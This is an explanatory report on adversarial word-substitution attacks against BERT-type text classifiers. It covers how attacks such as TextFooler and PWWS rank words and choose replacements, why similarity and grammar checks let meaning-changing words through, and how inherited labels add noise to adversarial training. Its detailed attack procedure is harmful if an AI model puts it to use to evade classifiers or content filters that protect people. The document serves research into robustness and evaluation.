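# Label noise from adversarial word substitution and overfitting in text classifiers

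## Word substitution attacks, inherited labels and overfitting

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one class from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. An adversarial word substitution attacks a classifier by replacing a few words of a text, usually with supposed synonyms, until the classifier's output changes. The replacements should not change how human readers would classify the text. Developers use the altered texts to find a classifier's weak points and as extra training material, hoping to make the next version more resistant to such attacks. Every training text needs a label, and an altered text normally keeps the label of the original. If the substitution has changed what readers understand, that inherited label may be wrong, and the classifier then learns from an error.

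Many people now classify texts by writing instructions for a large language model, which needs no training set that could contain wrong labels. People still train classifiers, though, because they can be more accurate and cost less. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the predictors of 24 published language-processing papers with models that need only a question and a list of possible answers, and concluded that training on labelled examples remains the most accurate option. With 500 labels, classifiers of the BERT type described below closed a median 59% of the gap between the untrained model and each paper's own method, and an open large language model trained on the same labels closed 97%. On four standard benchmarks, Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found that BERT-type classifiers matched or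 beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.

### How a classifier learns from labels

The four-word film review "the acting is amateurish" comes from a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks that Asthana, Xie and colleagues compiled in *TCAB* (2022). A neural classifier computes a score for each class, then uses softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier gave this review a 63.7% probability of being negative, so it classified the review as negative.

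The label in the training set is a one-hot vector, with 1 for the assigned class and 0 for every other. Training compares this vector with the classifier's predicted probabilities using the cross-entropy loss, which for a one-hot label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the assigned class. The loss is 0.45 at a probability of 63.7% and 0.01 at 99%, and it reaches zero only at 100%. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce the average loss, so a one-hot label keeps pushing the classifier towards certainty, whether or not that certainty is justified.

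Most of the classifiers in this literature start from BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) split the model's training into two stages. In pre-training, the model processes unlabelled text (800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia) and learns mainly to predict hidden word pieces. In fine-tuning, developers add one output layer and continue training on labelled examples for a specific task. The new layer takes as input the network's final vector for a special marker placed at the start of every text. In the smaller BERT this vector has 768 numbers, so a two-class task needs only 1,536 new weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all of the roughly 110 million pre-trained ones. Some of the film-review datasets used for fine-tuning hold fewer than 10,000 texts.

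### One film review, changed twice

In a made-up example, an attack replaces "amateurish" with "unskilled" in a film review, and the classifier's prediction changes to "positive". A reader still sees a complaint about the acting, so the prediction is wrong, and the new text with its old label, "negative", is a useful training example.

The other swap comes from a real attack, IGA, which turned the review into "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier classified the new review as positive with 62.3% confidence, and the attack counts as a success because the prediction changed. But the new review is praise, as Asthana and colleagues point out, so the classifier was right.

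They gathered these texts to study how to recognise attacks. A developer training a sentiment classifier on them would usually copy the label "negative" onto both, which is correct for "unskilled" but wrong for "enthusiastic". The classifier gives the "enthusiastic" text a 37.7% probability of being negative, so the loss is 0.98, whereas the correct label would have given 0.47. Each training step on this mislabelled example moves the network towards classifying praise as negative. The network can reduce the loss by treating "enthusiastic" as a negative word in general, which would make it less accurate on ordinary reviews, or by memorising this one sentence as an exception.

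| Text | Class a reader would give | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| the acting is amateurish | negative | negative |
| the acting is unskilled | negative | negative |
| the acting is wooden | negative | negative |
| the acting is enthusiastic | positive | negative |

The "wooden" row, also invented, shows that a swap can change a text's meaning without changing its class. Wooden acting is a different fault from amateurish acting, but the review is still negative. In a news example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack on a BERT classifier changed the day of a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday. The report now gives the wrong day, but its topic is the same.

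An adversarial example is meaning-changing if readers would say it no longer means the same as the original. It is label-changing if readers would also put it in a different class. Only some meaning-changing examples are label-changing, and only those carry a wrong label into training, so a high count of meaning-changing examples is a warning sign but does not show how many labels are wrong.

Inherited labels cause much less trouble for image classifiers. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Elephant in the Room* that a picture of a panda with faint noise added is still a picture of a panda, so an image that looks like the original almost always keeps its class. In text, a sentence can stay similar to the original and still change class. An attack that could swap "amazing" for "awful" would immediately fool any sentiment classifier and prove nothing. Their subtler example replaces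 "good" with "tolerable", which hardly changes the sentence but may well flip its sentiment.

The usual formal definition does not rule such cases out. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) ask that an adversarial text keep its meaning, read fluently and be classified the same way by humans. But their mathematical condition requires only that the classifier's answer change and that a computed similarity between the old and new texts stay above a threshold. It omits the human classification because no program can look it up. Work on large language models has adopted the same idea of an adversarial text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) defines it as one that preserves the meaning and still makes the model misclassify.

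### Training on altered texts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard objective. They worked with images; for words it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for a text, y for its label, B(x) for the set of altered versions of x that the attack may use, and L for the loss. The inner part of the formula is the loss on the allowed rewording of each text where the classifier does worst. The outer part minimizes the average of these worst losses over the weights.

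The y inside the brackets is the label of the original text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) defines the allowed set as pairs of an altered text and the original label, and its substitution lists are meant to contain words that are likely to preserve that label. So the objective makes sense only if every text in B(x) keeps the original label. If "enthusiastic" is allowed as a substitute, the inner search tends to choose it, because a classifier that handles the word correctly will have a far higher loss on praise labelled "negative" than on any paraphrase that preserves the label. This tendency gets stronger as the classifier improves.

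Developers put the objective into practice in several ways, which differ in what they alter and how often.

Adversarial data augmentation is the simplest way to train on altered texts. The developer attacks a finished classifier once, adds the altered texts to the training set with their inherited labels, and trains a new classifier. The added texts do not change as the new classifier trains.

Adversarial training with real words generates new altered texts against the current model throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. A 20-word review with 50 candidate replacements per word has more than 10³⁴ possible versions, so attacks search by rules of thumb and still need many runs of the classifier. As a compromise, Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, fine-tune for one pass over the ordinary data and then, before each of three further passes,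 attack training texts until they have altered versions equal to 20% of the training set. Each altered text keeps its old label, and the loss on these pairs counts as much as the loss on the originals. If the attack fails to change the classifier's answer, they skip the text and attack another. The added texts are therefore all ones on which the classifier changed its answer, including any on which it was right to do so. Terms are used loosely in this literature, and Yoo and Qi themselves remark that adversarial training can be regarded as data augmentation with hard examples.

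Adversarial training with embedding-space perturbations alters the vectors that represent words in a neural network, called embeddings, and leaves the words themselves unchanged. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, shifted these vectors a small fixed distance in the direction that most reduces the probability of the correct label. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, later applied a version of this to BERT-type models. Because the shifted vectors correspond to no real word and an attacker has no access to them, Miyato and colleagues proposed the method purely as a regulariser, to help the classifier generalise better, and not as a defence.

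Perturbing embeddings may also change a text's true label, but this is hard to check. In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) use "label-inversion" for a perturbation that flips the true class in a two-class task, and they treat the limit on perturbation size as the safeguard against it. However, a reader cannot look at a shifted vector and judge whether the review is still negative. Evidence from embedding-space training should therefore be applied to word substitution with caution, as should evidence from images.

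### What the measurements mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when an attack may alter them. The attack success rate is the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that the classifier gets wrong after it. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test reviews right and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 900, clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 30%, and the attack success rate is 67%.

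All three figures depend on labels, and the last two depend on inherited labels. If readers would put 150 of the 600 flipped reviews in the opposite class, the classifier got those 150 right and its true robust accuracy is 45%. Label-changing examples can therefore make a classifier look more fragile than it is, regardless of any effect they have in training.

Label noise is the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. For sentiment, the true label is the sentiment readers find in the text, which researchers have to estimate. Asthana and colleagues had five crowd workers rate each altered text in a sample and took the median rating. The five workers might disagree about a text like "the acting is tolerable", and a one-hot label cannot record that disagreement.

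*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the textbook terms for overfitting. A classifier's empirical error is its share of mistakes on the training set, and its true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. A classifier overfits when it fits the training data very well but does noticeably worse on new data. In practice, the sign is that training loss keeps falling while loss on held-out texts starts to rise. Robust overfitting is the same pattern when performance is measured under attack.

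Large networks often fit every training example and still generalise well, a puzzle that Sterkenburg and colleagues examine, so a perfect fit to the training set is not enough to diagnose overfitting. How the network reached the fit matters more. Memorisation means fitting individual examples without learning a rule that carries over to new texts. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), a study of image classifiers, gives a working definition of memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, such as randomly assigned labels. Fitting wrong labels is its simplest form, according to *On information captured by neural networks* (2023). For example, a sentiment classifier would be memorising if it learned the wrong label "negative" for "The acting is enthusiastic".

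*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that a perturbation introduces label noise when it shifts the true labels but the assigned ones stay the same, and introduces none when it leaves the true labels unchanged. It is harder to show that this noise causes overfitting, because other causes produce similar symptoms. Altered texts with correct labels may still hurt the classifier, since their wording is often odd. A network with 110 million weights can overfit a few thousand reviews even when their labels are correct. Wrong labels might also lower accuracy by teaching a bad rule, with no memorisation involved. To attribute overfitting to the labels, an experiment has to change them while keeping the texts fixed, or nearly fixed.

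This raises the questions of whether wrong inherited labels cause overfitting in text classifiers and which remedies help. Some candidate remedies keep label-changing words out of the training set, and some correct or soften the labels after the attack. Others leave the wrong labels in place and try to stop the network from memorising them. Flooding, for example, stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level.

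## How replacement words are chosen and checked, and how meaning is lost

Words such as "enthusiastic" get into altered texts because a program picks the replacements, and a few automatic checks, rather than a reader, screen them. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) describes the procedure that most attacks share and then tests its parts. The attack lists candidate replacements for each word of the text and chooses which word to replace first. It then tries the candidates one at a time, rejects any new text that fails its constraints, and stops as soon as the classifier mislabels a text that passes.

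### The attack step by step

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published with their definition of an adversarial text, is the usual example of a word-substitution attack. The attacker cannot see the classifier's weights but can submit texts and read the probabilities it returns.

TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct class falls:

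$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Here X is the text, $X_{\setminus i}$ is the same text without its i-th word, and $F_Y$ is the probability of the correct class Y. If deleting the word changes the classifier's answer, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new class. In the earlier example, "the acting is amateurish" had a 63.7% probability of being negative. If deleting "acting" lowered this to 60%, "acting" would score 0.037. If deleting "amateurish" lowered it to 45%, the answer would become "positive", and the word would score the fall of 0.187 plus an equal rise for "positive", or 0.374 in all. The attack would therefore start with "amateurish". TextFooler skips stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar.

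For the top-ranked word, TextFooler collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings and keeps those with the same part of speech. It puts each one into the text and uses a second network, a sentence encoder, to compute how similar the new text is to the old one. It discards candidates below a similarity threshold and runs the classifier on the rest. If any of them changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler keeps the one with the highest similarity and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that most reduces the probability of the correct class and goes on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace. On film reviews averaging 20 words, it cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing about three words per review.

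Two attacks from 2026 still replace words with synonyms and use automatic scores to keep the altered text close to the original. *LBA* (2026) is designed for an attacker who sees only the predicted class, without probabilities. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares several altered texts on stand-in models before trying them on the target model.

### Why a search for errors turns up changed meanings

The attack is effective mostly because it ranks the words and targets those that provide the evidence for the class. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on film reviews and 80.8% on news, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the ranked attack. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared orders of replacement on a task in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack began with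 the most important words, to 20.2% in random order, and to 27.2% when it began with the least important.

Many of the words that most affect a good sentiment classifier's output are also the ones readers use to infer the sentiment, so replacing them with anything but a close paraphrase changes the evidence for readers too. The overlap is only partial, though. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a BERT classifier changed its answer on a long, angry review from negative to positive when "story" became "plot". A reader would still judge the review negative, and attacks are meant to find errors of this kind.

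The search then picks out the candidates that change the classifier's answer, whether because the classifier erred or because the meaning changed. For example, a word might have 50 candidates, of which 47 are paraphrases and three reverse the sentiment. If the classifier errs on 2% of the paraphrases and correctly changes its answer on 90% of the reversals, then on average 0.94 paraphrases and 2.7 reversals will change the answer. Reversals are 6% of the candidates but 74% of those that change the answer. If the classifier errs on only 0.5% of the paraphrases, that share rises to 92%.

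Some attacks choose the candidate with the largest effect. The one in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) picks the synonym that most raises the probability of the least likely class. In the paper's example, "hate" becomes "abhor", which barely changes the meaning, but the paper also warns that without a similarity constraint the altered texts can drift far from the original meaning. TextFooler keeps the successful text most similar to the original, which would counteract this drift if the similarity score followed meaning closely.

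### Four sources of candidates

WordNet is a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense of a word. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, built the attack PWWS on it. For each word they take the set $L_i$ of all its WordNet synonyms and choose

$$w_i^{*} = \arg\max_{w' \in L_i} \big( P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x') \big)$$

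where x′ is the text with w′ in place of the original word and y is the correct class. The chosen synonym is therefore the one that takes most probability away from the correct class. PWWS multiplies this drop by a weight for the importance of the original word, and the product determines the order of replacement.

PWWS may replace the name of a person, place or organisation with a frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class. In a sports report, it could replace a football club with an oil company, since both are organisations. Such a swap removes a clue to the topic and adds a misleading one, for readers as well as for the classifier. Even ordinary synonyms can shift the tone. In a film review among Ren and colleagues' samples, "funny as hell" becomes "laughable as hell". The rest of the review still recommends the film, so the label "positive" holds, but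 "laughable" is close to an insult.

TextFooler takes its candidates from word embeddings, which place words near each other if they occur in similar contexts, even when their meanings differ. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "hot" and "cold", which standard embeddings place close together because both occur in sentences like "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog", can also look as similar as true synonyms. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), the embeddings of newer transformer models still have this problem.

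Jin and colleagues use counter-fitted embeddings to choose TextFooler's replacement words. Counter-fitting uses existing lists of synonyms and antonyms to adjust trained word vectors, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. It does not separate pairs that are on neither list. "Singapore" and "Malaysia" are neither synonyms nor antonyms, and in one TextFooler text that Chiang and Lee reprint, arthritis patients in Singapore become bursitis patients in Malaysia.

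The other two attacks get their candidates from BERT, which is pre-trained mainly to predict hidden words. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) hide the word and use BERT's predictions for the gap, so any word that fits the sentence can become a candidate. They note that BERT may predict "bad" for "the food was good", and they rely on later checks to remove it. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible, because if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. They then take BERT's most probable predictions for the word's position. Chiang and Lee call this method reconstruction. BERT still does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues also filter out antonyms with a dictionary. They concede that antonyms and unrelated words sometimes get through.

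BAE uses masking and BERT-Attack uses reconstruction, according to the two attacks' own papers and the code in *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, a module of the open-source attack library TextAttack. Chiang and Lee reverse the two, but this does not affect their measurements of the methods, which they ran themselves.

| Attack | Candidates for a word | Checks on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms in any sense; for names, also a name from other classes | none |
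| TextFooler | nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions with the word visible | antonym filter for sentiment tasks, sentence similarity |
| BAE | BERT's predictions with the word hidden | part of speech, sentence similarity |

### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee's example for WordNet is a film review with the sentence "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and WordNet lists one synonym for that sense, "commend". "Recommend" can also mean "push for something", as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and for that sense WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the senses, so all three words are candidates, although only "commend" keeps the meaning of the review. PWWS then picks the candidate that most lowers the classifier's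 probability for the class "positive". This is likely to be "urge", because "I highly urge it" expresses no clear opinion of the film, while "I highly commend it" is still plain praise.

Chiang and Lee measured how often replacements keep the original word's sense in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts AG-News articles into four topics. They used a language-processing toolkit to guess the sense of each original word and then looked up the replacement. Of 26,600 replaced words, 5,398 (20.2%) were replaced with a synonym in the right sense and 20,055 (75.4%) with a synonym of another sense. Another 3.8% were replaced with a different form of the same word, such as a noun for a verb. An appendix to the paper gives slightly different shares for the same swaps, 16.2% and 73.2%, but wrong-sense synonyms are still the large majority. The average altered text contained 6.4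 replaced words, of which 1.3 were replaced with synonyms in the right sense. In attacks on other neural classifiers (LSTM, CNN and RoBERTa), between 70% and 75% of the swaps used a synonym of the wrong sense.

The other three sources did much worse. For each word TextFooler replaced in its attacks on the same news texts, Chiang and Lee drew 30 candidates by each method and counted how many were of each kind.

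| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best of the three sources contained a synonym in the right sense for only about one word in five. In a headline about a private team that plans to launch a rocket, the embedding neighbours of "team" included "squad" but also "machine", "appliance" and "computer". With the word hidden, BERT predicted "helicopter", "charity" and "google".

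Chiang and Lee's figures suggest that the constraints do little to remove bad words from a poor candidate set. Among the candidates drawn from embedding neighbours, 90.7% belonged to the "other" group and 0.7% were synonyms in the right sense. Among the 49,510 words that TextFooler substituted in its attacks on the BERT classifier, after all its checks, the shares were 90.9% and 0.8%. The sets are not exactly comparable because TextFooler draws 50 candidates and Chiang and Lee drew 30.

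### Why the checks let wrong words through

Chiang and Lee tested the three usual constraints one at a time, starting with word similarity. This check accepts a replacement if its embedding is close enough to the original word's. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) to measure how well the check separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the check accepts. AUPR combines both over all thresholds. A perfect check scores 1.0 and, in this set-up, guessing scores 0.5.

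The check scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense. The embedding has one vector per word regardless of the sentence, so "urge" is as close to "recommend" in a film review as in a travel warning. The check scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which is worse than guessing, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is. A stricter threshold therefore favours wrong word forms over synonyms.

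The good result for antonyms follows from counter-fitting, which pushes the vectors of listed antonyms apart. But a replacement can reverse a review's verdict without being a listed antonym of the original word. "Enthusiastic" is not an antonym of "amateurish", and "tolerable" is not an antonym of "good", so a check that catches listed antonyms may well accept both replacements.

Sentence similarity could in principle make up for this, because a sentence encoder takes context into account when it turns a whole passage into one vector. Most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder. Chiang and Lee chose between one and ten of the positions that TextFooler had changed and filled them with words of a single kind: right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, other word forms, antonyms, or random common or rare words. They then compared the 15 words around each change with the original passage,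 as TextFooler and BAE do.

Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the right sense of a word scored no higher than synonyms for the wrong sense. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. The scores for good and bad replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Comparing whole texts instead of 15-word passages raised the scores further. Two encoders further trained on sentence pairs rated for similarity were better at telling antonyms from synonyms, but at least one of them still could not pick out the right sense. Two stronger general-purpose encoders did no better than the Universal Sentence Encoder.

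Chiang and Lee attribute this to training, since most encoders do not learn to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that the usual definition of sentence similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the SONAR encoder gave a similarity of 0.96 to two versions of a sentence about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. One pair is weak evidence, but it fits Chiang and Lee's curves.

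With the sentence check, TextFooler replaced "place" in "melrose place" with "spot" instead of "mise". The check also made the attack somewhat harder, as BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell to 11.5% with it, compared with 6.2% without it. It mainly removes words unrelated to the original, which are not the ones most likely to give a fluent text the wrong label.

An insensitive encoder also makes weak evidence look strong. Li and colleagues enlarged BERT-Attack's candidate sets, found that sentence similarity fell by less than 2%, and concluded that the added candidates were all reasonable. The score would have stayed high even if many of them had been unreasonable. Garg and Ramakrishnan noticed the same weakness in their own results. A version of BAE that also inserts words scored higher on similarity than the version that only replaces them, but readers rated its texts as less natural.

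Attacks also differ in how they apply the similarity check. According to Chiang and Lee, BAE compares each new text with the one from the previous step instead of the original, so small changes can add up. With Garg and Ramakrishnan's threshold of 0.8, two steps that each just pass can leave the final text with a similarity of 0.28 to the original. For BERT-Attack, TextAttack cites correspondence with the author, who checked only finished texts, using thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 for long film reviews and between 0 and 0.2 for sentence pairs. The TextAttack library uses 0.2 throughout, which rejects very little if random words can score 0.80.

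The last constraint is grammar. TextFooler-Adj, a stricter version of TextFooler from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), checks it with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and used rules to put verbs into the wrong form, as in "plans to has". They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. Such phrases are rare in ordinary writing, and Chiang and Lee advise testing any grammar checker on the abnormal sentences that attacks produce before relying on it.

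The word check's high similarity thresholds favour other forms of the same word, and the grammar check, LanguageTool, misses many of the ungrammatical ones. In TextFooler-Adj's attacks on the BERT news classifier, 43% of the replacements were other forms of the original word, such as "voted" for "vote". These replacements make a text clumsy but will seldom change its class, so they do less harm as training examples than fluent words with the wrong meaning.

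### What the word counts leave open

Chiang and Lee require a valid replacement to be at least a synonym in WordNet, which can be too strict. In "the restaurant service was poor", Garg and Ramakrishnan recommend replacing "poor" with "terrible". This keeps both the complaint and the label, but WordNet does not list the two words as synonyms. The large "other" group must contain some words like this, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge it. Their automatic guesses at word senses will also contain mistakes. In one news text, they count replacing "world" with "cosmos" as a wrong-sense swap, yet "around the cosmos" is still easy to understand.

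The standard can also be too lenient, because a synonym in the right sense may not fit the sentence. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) argues that a good substitute must suit the whole context. These errors have opposite effects, and their exact sizes are unknown, but the lists for "team" suggest that most of the "other" words are unsuitable.

Chiang and Lee's study covers only English. Attack designers have applied the method to other languages. For example, *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) takes candidates from BERT and checks them with a sentence encoder. Chiang and Lee expect the same faults wherever attacks use the same components, but did not test this.

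For label noise, the most important limit is that the study evaluates the replacement words, not whether the text's class has changed. How often a wrong word changes the class depends on the task. Jin and colleagues observe that a changed word may leave the sentiment of a review intact, whereas replacing "kid" with "girl" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Chiang and Lee's main figures come from classifying news by topic, where a text can lose much of its meaning and keep its class. In one PWWS text, "lineage" replaces "blood" in a report that a scientist analysed the blood of a poisoned Ukrainian presidential candidate, but the report is still world news. In another, the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" becomes "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". The text below it still describes research on peptides, but a reader relying on the headline might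 classify it as business.

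## How often readers give an altered text a different label

To find out how many inherited labels are wrong, people have to label the altered texts without seeing the originals. Several groups have done this, and the share of texts that kept their label ranged from barely half to more than nine in ten. Two other published figures that sound far worse, "around 90%" invalid and "96% to 99%" not preserving meaning, measure something other than label changes.

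### Nine attacks on short reviews

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) provides the most useful numbers because it also reports how often readers agree with the labels of unaltered texts. The study ran nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, that were trained on film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and customer reviews from Yelp. It used only texts of up to 50 words.

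This report has already mentioned TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE and IGA. Of the other four attacks, CLARE gets its replacements from a language model, as BAE does. FGA and PSO, like IGA, produce successive generations of altered texts and keep the best ones. The Kuleshov attack makes one greedy replacement after another.

In the first part of an online questionnaire given to 378 adults, each participant read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in mixed order, and marked each as positive or negative. Nobody saw two versions of the same text in this part. Participants gave the original texts the dataset's label 88.78% of the time, and gave the altered texts their original's label 71.86% of the time. Weak English does not explain the gap, since native speakers chose the original's label for 70.7% of the altered texts and people with limited working English chose it for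 72.4%.

It is tempting to conclude that 28% of the inherited labels are wrong. But readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the texts that nobody had altered, so some of the 28% is ordinary disagreement. Suppose an attack truly changes the class of a share *f* of the texts. On the rest, readers should choose the inherited label as often as they do on unaltered texts, 88.78% of the time. Where the class has changed, readers will choose the inherited label only by mistake, which with two classes happens 11.22% of the time. Together this gives

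$$0.7186 = 0.8878\,(1-f) + 0.1122\,f = 0.8878 - 0.7756\,f$$

and so *f* is about 0.22. Dyrmishi and colleagues do not make this estimate themselves. It is simple arithmetic on their percentages, and it assumes that readers err equally often on altered and unaltered texts. They probably do not. Participants rated the clarity of the altered texts at 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals. If awkward wording lowered their accuracy to 80% even where the class had not changed, *f* would be only 14%.

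The questionnaire also had no "neutral" option, so participants could only guess at altered texts that no longer expressed a clear sentiment, and there were probably some of these. If they caused the whole drop, they would make up 44% of the altered texts, and their inherited labels would be no better than a coin toss. Counting each of these labels as half an error again gives 22 wrong labels per 100 texts, so the estimate stays the same.

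The same calculation gives very different results for different attacks. The last column of the table shows a separate rating. Participants saw altered texts next to their originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Attack | Readers chose the inherited label | Estimated share of changed labels | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% | 1.70 |
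| CLARE | 55.4% | 43% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 33% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 23% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 6% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 3% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2% | 2.58 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 22% | 2.11 |

The 22% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular training set. If a developer adds BAE texts to short reviews, nearly half of the added labels may be wrong, but adding TextFooler texts may introduce very few wrong labels. IGA changed the label least often of all the attacks, so its replacement of "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" is not typical of its changes. In this study IGA could replace at most 20% of a text's words, whereas most of the others could replace up to 40%. The figures for single attacks are also rough, because each is based on between 88 and 233 answers. For TextFooler, with 192 answers,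 the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10%.

The evaluations published with new attacks had usually involved far fewer people. Dyrmishi and colleagues' literature survey lists two judges for TextFooler (Jin and colleagues), three for BERT-Attack, six for PWWS and none for IGA. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the conclusions of such small studies overly optimistic. In their own data on labels, however, TextFooler's texts did not differ significantly from unaltered ones. The only other attacks for which this was true were FGA, IGA and Kuleshov.

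### Successful and failed attacks on long reviews

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked whether people would make better substitutions than programs. They had 43 crowd workers replace single words in IMDb film reviews and told them to keep the meaning and grammar intact. After each replacement, the workers saw how a RoBERTa classifier's output changed. Mozes and colleagues then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews and had a separate group of people rate the sentiment of every resulting text from 1 to 5, with three or four ratings per text on average.

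People changed the classifier's answer on 49% of the reviews, but only 58% of their successful texts kept the original sentiment. The automatic attacks kept it more often, with 82% for BAE and PSO, 86% for the genetic attack (called FGA above) and 93% for TextFooler. This may be because the interface highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, which could have led people to change the words that express the sentiment.

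The study also covers texts on which the attack had failed, meaning that the classifier kept its answer despite the changes.

| Source of the replacements | Short reviews, successful attacks (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | IMDb reviews, successful attacks (Mozes and colleagues) | IMDb reviews, failed attacks (Mozes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 58% | 90% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% | 97% |
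| PSO | 63.5% | 82% | – |
| FGA | 84.2% | 86% | 98% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% | – |

For each source with enough failed attacks to compare, texts that changed the classifier's answer had lost their original sentiment much more often than texts that did not. This would be expected if searching for a changed answer also selects for changed meaning. Part of the gap may instead arise because reviews with very strong sentiment are harder both to attack and to misread. But developers who train on altered texts usually keep only the successful attacks, so the figures for successful attacks are the ones that apply to their training sets.

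BAE and PSO do much better here than in the study of short reviews, most likely because these texts are longer. In one IMDb review, the writer complains about "one of the dullest movies" ever seen. TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", and PSO replaced it with "deepest". Each new sentence reads as praise on its own, but the readers, who saw the whole review, still gave both versions the most negative rating possible. A 20-word review would give them far fewer other clues.

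### Texts in the middle of the scale

Asthana and colleagues found a much lower rate for the same kind of review. They had crowd workers rate 5,581 texts from twelve attacks on three models of the same type, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The rate was about 81% for the three datasets of abusive comments, but for sentiment it was only 48.3% on tweets about climate change, 50.7% on short film-review phrases and 52.4% on IMDb reviews.

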